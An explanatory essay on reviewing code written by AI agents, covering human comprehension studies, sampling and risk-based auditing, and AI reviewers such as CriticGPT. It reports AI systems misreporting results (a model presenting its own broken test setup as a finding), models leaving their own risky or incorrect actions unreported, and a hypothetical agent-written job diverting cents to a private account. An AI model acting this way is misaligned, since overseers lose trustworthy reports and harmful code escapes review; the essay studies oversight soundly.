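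Afterwards, the students answered twelve questions about their own code. Six tested whether they remembered what was in it, and six tested whether they could explain what a piece of it was for or predict the effect of changing it. Then they had to add features without the agent.

The students with the agent finished the game faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions. They did little better than the others at adding features, even though they started from better code, and they did worse once Balepur and colleagues adjusted for that advantage.

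Beginners using the agent submitted code as accurate as more skilled students' code but understood it less well. A manager who saw only the finished games couldn't have told which students understood their code. This matters for assigning responsibility, because the person who requested a change may be no better able to explain it than a stranger.

Reviewing the agent's edits seemed to help somewhat. Students who accepted edits file by file got 78% of the questions right, compared with 62% for those whose edits went through automatically when they sent the next prompt. But these groups had only seven and six members, and the file-by-file group had scored higher on an earlier skills test. That group still averaged lower than the students who had written their own code.

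Students also understood their code better when the agent had written fewer lines and a smaller proportion of comments. This is weak evidence that short, plain code helps human readers and that comments get in their way. There were only 27 students, and nobody assigned them short or long code, so those who understood more may have asked for simpler programs. They also answered without the full code in front of them, which made short files easier because there was less to remember, whereas an auditor can keep the file open. Some students said that comments had helped them find where to add a feature, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

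### What more legible code would relieve

In this evidence, reviewers face three separate problems: there is too much code to read, some of it is hard to follow, and they may defer to the agent or lose the skill to question it. More legible code would help with all three, but to different degrees.

More legible code would do little to reduce the amount that reviewers have to read. If agents wrote code that people could read twice as fast, the million lines would still take 1,200 hours, almost half of three engineers' time over five months. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the load on each reviewer doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, which would have used up the whole gain. Writing less code would help more directly. So would splitting it into smaller changes that reviewers can take in one at a time, though the total would stay the same.

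Legibility should help reviewers most when the code is hard to follow. A good test would plant the same faults in a readable and an unreadable version of one program and count how many faults reviewers found in each. The closest experiments varied something else. Earlier research cited by Shen and Xi's group found that descriptive names helped programmers find faults faster. Tao and Kim found in 2015 that students did better at review tasks when a tool had separated unrelated changes, but di Biase and colleagues didn't find that this helped people catch more faults. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* summarises another experiment, in which 11 people reviewed code with a tool that analyses what a change could affect. They worked faster and found more bugs. That result favours giving auditors something besides the code, although 11 people are too few to settle much.

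Even very readable code can't supply a reason that nobody recorded. Many of the complaints in Newman and colleagues' survey are about missing reasons. For example, any programmer can read the two-line refund function, but no rewording of those lines would show that the agent had guessed the rounding rule.

Legible code helps least when reviewers defer to the agent or have lost skill. It may make review less tiring, which would be useful because 56% of Newman and colleagues' respondents found review more mentally draining than before, while 24% disagreed. But a reviewer who trusts the agent won't examine code closely just because it is clear. Tidy code could even reduce scrutiny by giving the reviewer less reason to pause. In the web game experiment, some students saw a working page and felt no need to look at the code.

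Reviewers' loss of skill is a slower problem. Developers have traditionally learned from one another in review, but 62% of respondents said reviews now felt less like mentoring, and half said they were less useful for learning new approaches to coding. Balepur and colleagues cite earlier studies in which AI tools built to complete tasks impaired people's learning of new skills. If this continues, companies will have fewer people who could judge even well-written code. This calls for measures such as comprehension audits and time to practise rather than changes to how functions are written.

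### Reading a selection

Auditors don't have to read all the code, however. An auditor of a company's accounts checks some transactions and infers the state of the rest. A code auditor can do something similar, such as reviewing a random sample of changes or the changes that could do the most damage.

Random sampling works well for faults that turn up often. Let s be the share of changes that people read, d the chance that a reader spots a fault in a change that has one, and k the number of faulty changes. The chance of finding at least one of them is roughly

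1 − (1 − s × d)ᵏ

Suppose the shop's agents have made 1,500 pull requests, 30 of which contain some kind of rounding mistake. People read a tenth of them and spot faults 44% of the time, as in the arcade game experiment. Each faulty change then has a 0.1 × 0.44 = 4.4% chance of someone reading it and noticing the fault. The chance of catching at least one of the 30 is

1 − (1 − 0.044)³⁰ ≈ 74%

Finding one would be enough to make the shop suspicious of how its agents handle rounding, and someone could then search for the others. If the changes were about as long as those at OpenAI, this would take roughly 240 hours of reading instead of 2,400.

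Sampling is unlikely to catch a single bad change. If only one of the 1,500 pull requests adds the scheduled job that moves leftover cents to a private account, k is 1 and the chance of catching it is 4.4%. Even if people read every line, the chance would rise to only 44%, because they miss 56% of faults.

A clean sample is also weaker evidence than it seems, because reviewers miss some faults. If reviewers who catch every fault find none in 300 random changes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all changes are faulty. If they catch only 44% of faults, they can only be that confident that the rate is below about 2.3%. To learn what share its reviewers catch, a company has to plant some faults and see how many they find. Few companies seem likely to be doing that now, since only 22% of the LeadDev respondents said their organisations even track the defects that reach production.

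Choosing which changes to review by their risk works better for catching rare, serious faults. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that an engineer who owns the area should look at any change to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structure or shared interfaces, whoever wrote it. At CodeRabbit, most low-risk changes ship without human review. Engineers who ship risky changes without requesting human review must send their changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

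Suppose 60 of the shop's 1,500 pull requests affect refunds or payments. Two people could each read all of them in about 190 hours altogether. If each misses 56% of faults and their misses are unrelated, both will miss

0.56 × 0.56 ≈ 31%

so together they find 69%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a fault that one person overlooks is often one that others overlook too. Neither reader will catch the missing cent if neither thinks of adding up the refunds.

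Finding the 60 is the hard part. In the LeadDev survey, 68% said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny. A list of important files isn't enough. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written change that fixed a problem in an email program but would also have spoiled the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the code had been added, and a list of important files might well have left out the file involved.

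The shop can choose which payment code to audit by what the code is able to do. If only one small module holds the key to the payment company's service, all other code has to go through that module to send money. An ordinary program can then list every place that calls the module, and people can read those places and the module itself. The scheduled job would show up as a new caller, regardless of the pull request's description. `refund_for_item` is trickier because it only calculates an amount and passes it on, so the auditor also has to trace the amounts back to where they are calculated. Having the module check the total would save much of that work.

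Reviewers still have to confirm that the rest of the code can't get around the module, for instance by writing to the accounts database directly. They can test this by reading a random sample of the supposedly harmless code. Because the sample is random, an agent can't avoid it by learning which files people usually read.

How much of this is worth doing depends on the software. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, says that someone working alone on a program nobody uses yet faces a different problem from a team that looks after a ten-year-old application. In an application that old, probably nobody organised the code for auditors, and finding everything that can move money could take weeks.

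In Newman and colleagues' survey, 25% of the respondents who described how they use AI for review used it to decide which parts of a pull request deserved attention, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests did. This saves time, but reviewers won't see the dangerous changes that the AI ranks too low.

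## Whether AI reviewers can replace human readers

If AI reviewers could find the faults that people look for, companies could let agents write code purely for other agents. Successor agents would extend the code, an AI reviewer would audit it, and people would read only the reviewer's reports.

Two observations support this idea. First, checking is often easier than writing. Working out a fair refund policy takes some thought, but once somebody suggests returning all three items from the $10.00 order, anyone can see that a cent is missing. Second, an AI reviewer doesn't get tired. People would need about 2,400 hours to read the million lines that Lopopolo's team produced, and they would miss many of the faults.

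### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea on code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), as part of their work on scalable oversight. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and ChatGPT's answer and points out problems in the answer.

Most of CriticGPT's training data came from planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell which critiques had caught it. CriticGPT learned to write the kind of critique they ranked highly.

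CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. On code with ChatGPT's own mistakes, raters preferred the models' critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the library the code used. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely have beaten the models.

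The models also reported more bugs that didn't exist. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and made fewer false claims. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. In this experiment, people helped mainly by removing false findings and found little that the model had missed.

The code was also short. CriticGPT couldn't search a repository or follow a problem from one file to another, and McAleese and colleagues didn't investigate bugs spread over many lines.

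### AI reviewers in use

Current AI reviewers can search whole repositories, and AI companies use them on their own code. Agents on Lopopolo's team review one another's changes. In the Bun port, two Claude sessions reviewed each change, but at least 19 regressions got past both the reviews and the tests.

AI review has also spread on public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests by coding agents in data from January 2024 to April 2026. An AI reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%). The number of these AI-reviewed pull requests rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to about 80,000 in the third.

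The same product usually wrote the code and reviewed it. This happened in 208,145 pull requests, while a different product reviewed 45,269 (some pull requests had both kinds of review). When an AI reviewed Copilot's pull requests, Copilot was one of the reviewers 95.7% of the time.

Three of the four AI reviewers that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb compared left 58% to 65% more comments on pull requests from their own product than on others. But most of the difference came from a small number of pull requests with many comments, and the two groups differed in size, programming language and project. The comparison therefore gives little evidence for or against leniency toward a product's own code, which might be expected to result in fewer comments.

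Public records can show which products review code from which, and how often, but they rarely show which model a product used, and two products may run on the same one. This dataset also doesn't include human reviews, so a person may have read some of the same pull requests. It can't show whether the comments were right or how many faults the reviewers missed, because measuring that requires knowing where the faults are.

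### Rules that aren't in the code

Zietsman (2026) planted one fault in each of several small Python functions and asked AI models to review them without a specification. The first five faults were textbook mistakes, such as forgetting that most century years aren't leap years. Claude reviewed each function five times and caught the fault every time.

The next five functions each broke a convention of a field such as tax or insurance. Claude caught three of these faults in all five reviews and another in four of the five, but it never caught the last. The function it missed estimated interest rates by drawing a straight line between known values, whereas bond markets use a different curve. In all five reviews of that function, Claude raised a needless concern about sorting and called the function correct.

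Zietsman had to run this experiment twice. In the first run, comments in the code stated the conventions, so Claude could just compare the two. He removed the comments because they gave the answer away, but the help they gave Claude is a reason for companies to write such rules down.

He then gave five more functions to four reviewers. The table shows how many times each caught the fault in five attempts.

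| Function | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the trading day for natural gas | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function had swapped the rules for jets, which need a 30-minute reserve, and piston aircraft, which need 45. In all five reviews, Claude stated the swapped figures as the official rule. This is worse than just missing the fault, because a reader of the report would think the reviewer had checked them.

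The study was very small, and Zietsman chose the faults to test his hypothesis. Five reviews of one function by one model aren't five independent pieces of evidence. Two of the four reviewers used Anthropic models, Claude proposed the design, and a Claude Code agent carried it out. Newer models may know more of these conventions.

No model can learn a rule that nobody has published, though. An AI reviewer may well notice the leftover cent, since programmers have written about the problem for decades. But if the shop never wrote down its rounding policy, the reviewer can't tell whether the refund code follows it.

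### More effort or a second model

A larger study, *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), used 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All of them had passed a benchmark's tests, but according to stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct.

Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers had the repository and the issue description, and they could write and run tests.

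| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 33 | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 | 2 | 0.2 cents |
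| Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Each review costs 9.5 cents, so Opus could review 1,500 similar patches for about $140. But even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

An AI reviewer can skip work even though it never tires. At low effort, Opus produced no reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews, and it accepted the patch in all 18.

Raising Opus's effort from medium to high caught only one more wrong patch. Adding a second model would have helped more. Haiku at high effort rejected five wrong patches that Opus at medium had accepted, so together they would have caught 34, compared with 30 for Opus at high effort. The two reviews would also have cost less, at about 10.2 cents. However, the pair would have rejected between four and six correct patches instead of two. The figures for the pair come from comparing separate reviews,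 and with so few patches a difference of four catches could be chance. The study also counts Haiku's unreadable verdicts as rejections, including two at this setting.

The stricter tests may have been too strict. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue description didn't seem to require what the failing test checked, so accepting the patch may have been reasonable. Only six patches clearly broke a stated requirement, and Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those. This is encouraging, but six is a small number, and Opus itself sorted the patches into these groups.

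Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI review every change, and Zhang is a member of its project. Wang declares no competing interests. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the analysis scripts, computed the statistics and drafted the paper, which the three researchers then reviewed. They preregistered their plan only for the Opus part. Their conclusion that no setting is a strong safeguard at least goes against Shen's commercial interest.

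### When reviewers miss the same faults

Adding a second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, they both miss

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

If they have exactly the same blind spots, they both miss 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing. For cases in between, let m be the share of faults that each reviewer misses and ρ the correlation between their misses, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that they are identical. The share that both miss is

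m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as many missed faults as with independent reviewers.

Shen and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated real reviewers' misses are. Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed about 13 of the same patches. They missed 21 of the same patches, a correlation of about 0.57. Asking the same model twice seems to help even less. When Opus reviewed 20 of the patches again at high effort, it gave the same verdict every time.

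Opus and Haiku come from the same company, but models from different companies can also miss the same faults. In Zietsman's test of four reviewers, Claude and Codex missed the same two of five faults. Adding Gemini would have caught one of them, and none of the four caught the other.

Shared training isn't the only reason for such overlaps, since human reviewers also often overlook the same faults. A company needs to know whether an AI reviewer's misses overlap less with a person's than with another AI's. Zietsman cites a 2025 paper on generating tests in which models' errors were tightly clustered and people's were widely spread, which suggests that the overlap with a person's is smaller. But Shen and colleagues had no people review their patches, so their study can't show how many of the 21 a person would have caught.

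An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code. If the code assumes that jets need a 45-minute fuel reserve, a reviewer built on the same model will probably accept that assumption. Remembering an official fix can also lead a reviewer to accept wrong code. Opus could reproduce many of Django's official fixes from the issue description alone. At medium effort, it accepted 64% of the wrong patches when it remembered the whole fix and 27% when it remembered only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that it may have compared the patches with the remembered fix instead of checking them against the issue. However, issues whose fixes Opus remembers may also be harder to review, which could explain part of the difference, and Opus would have no fix to remember for private code.

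### Preference for their own work

A reviewer may also see a fault but judge it more leniently in its own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models scoring summaries of articles preferred their own. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which more advanced models were no less biased towards their own work, and sometimes more.

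The bias also affects code review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models judge code and other actions from four datasets, presenting the same action either as one the model had just taken or as one a user had submitted. The models were more likely to leave risky or incorrect actions unreported when the actions appeared to be their own. According to a post of the same name about these experiments, the effect was strongest when the model really had produced the work.

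An agent is a poor auditor of code it wrote in the same session. A company can avoid part of the problem by presenting the code to a new session as someone else's work, which Sumner did for the Bun port. A different model would be better still, because a new session of the same model has the same blind spots.

### What a person still has to read

Suppose an AI reviewer examines the refund change and reports that three refunds on a $10.00 order add up to $9.99. The manager has to understand this finding and decide whether it matters, even if the reviewer has approved the change. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews their comments described the defect. Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and described the defect in 14 of the 25 it accepted. Someone who read its comments as well as its verdicts would have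 been warned about 44 wrong patches instead of 30. They would have had more to read, though, and the study doesn't report how often reviewers raised similar concerns about correct patches.

The manager also needs evidence. The reviewer could show that an order of 1,000 cents with three items gives refunds of 333 cents each, and the manager could confirm this by running the code. Of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch, 216 included an example or a test result of this kind. A person can rerun such a test without reading much code.

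But a reviewer's test can reveal a real defect without showing that the patch is wrong. Reviewers rejected correct patches 27 times, and in 18 of these cases they had found a real defect that Django's official fix shares. Only one of the 27 rejections described a defect that didn't exist. Claude models also did this classification, and no person checked it. Rerunning the reviewer's test would usually have confirmed the defect, but a person would still have had to decide whether the patch needed to fix it.

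Evidence can also come from a badly designed test. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A person reading such a report has to know how the AI got its results as well as what they were. Newer models probably still need this kind of check, since *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models in a later test met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

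If someone disputes the finding, the person has to read the lines it concerns. The refund code has only two such lines, and the double slash explains the missing cent. These lines need to be legible to someone who hasn't read the rest of the file. Plain names and short functions help, while a compressed language such as ilo would force the person to rely on another AI's translation. Nobody knows in advance which lines will be disputed, so a company can't make only those lines readable. It could have an agent rewrite them on request, but then the person would be judging the rewritten version. The hardest cases are faults that aren't confined to a few lines, such as a refund that goes out twice because two services each retry a failed request.

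None of this helps when the reviewer finds nothing. Suppose the shop's agents make 1,500 changes that pass their tests, and 250 of them are wrong, about the same share as in the Django data. At the rates for Opus at medium effort, the reviewer would reject about 132 of the wrong changes and 71 of the correct ones. A person who investigated every rejection would look at 203 changes instead of 1,500, but would never see the 118 wrong changes that the reviewer accepted. To estimate how many get through, the shop would have to plant faults or sample the accepted changes, as it would with human reviewers. AI reviewers can also miss deliberately hidden faults, so a report of no faults isn't enough reason to trust code that can move money.

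### How to test partial reading

The CriticGPT experiment compared people working alone, models working alone, and people who had both the code and a model's comments. No group saw only the comments and the lines they referred to, which is how people would work if they stopped reading whole changes.

A better test would have three groups of experienced programmers review changes to a realistic program, some of them correct and some with known faults. One group would read the full changes without an AI report. Another would get the report, its evidence and the disputed lines. The third would get the report and the full changes. The reports would have to include the AI's real mistakes, both missed faults and false alarms. The experimenters would record how many faults each group let through, how many correct changes it blocked and how long it took.

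Studies of AI reviewers would need separate counts of faults that break a written requirement, faults that break an unwritten rule, and faults that involve several files. If people who had only the AI reviewer's report and the disputed lines caught about as many faults of one type as people who also had the full changes, partial reading would be enough for that type. If they caught fewer, someone would still have to read whole changes wherever that type of fault could do serious damage.

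The choice of AI reviewer would matter too. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose planting known faults in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the same model as the writer, a related model or an independent one. Adding human reviewers to that comparison would show which faults only people catch.

The experimenters should then repeat the whole test with the program rewritten to suit agents. If people with only the report and the disputed lines did equally well on both versions, a company could let agents write most of its code for one another. If they did worse on the rewritten version, the company would need readable code even though people would see only a few lines at a time.
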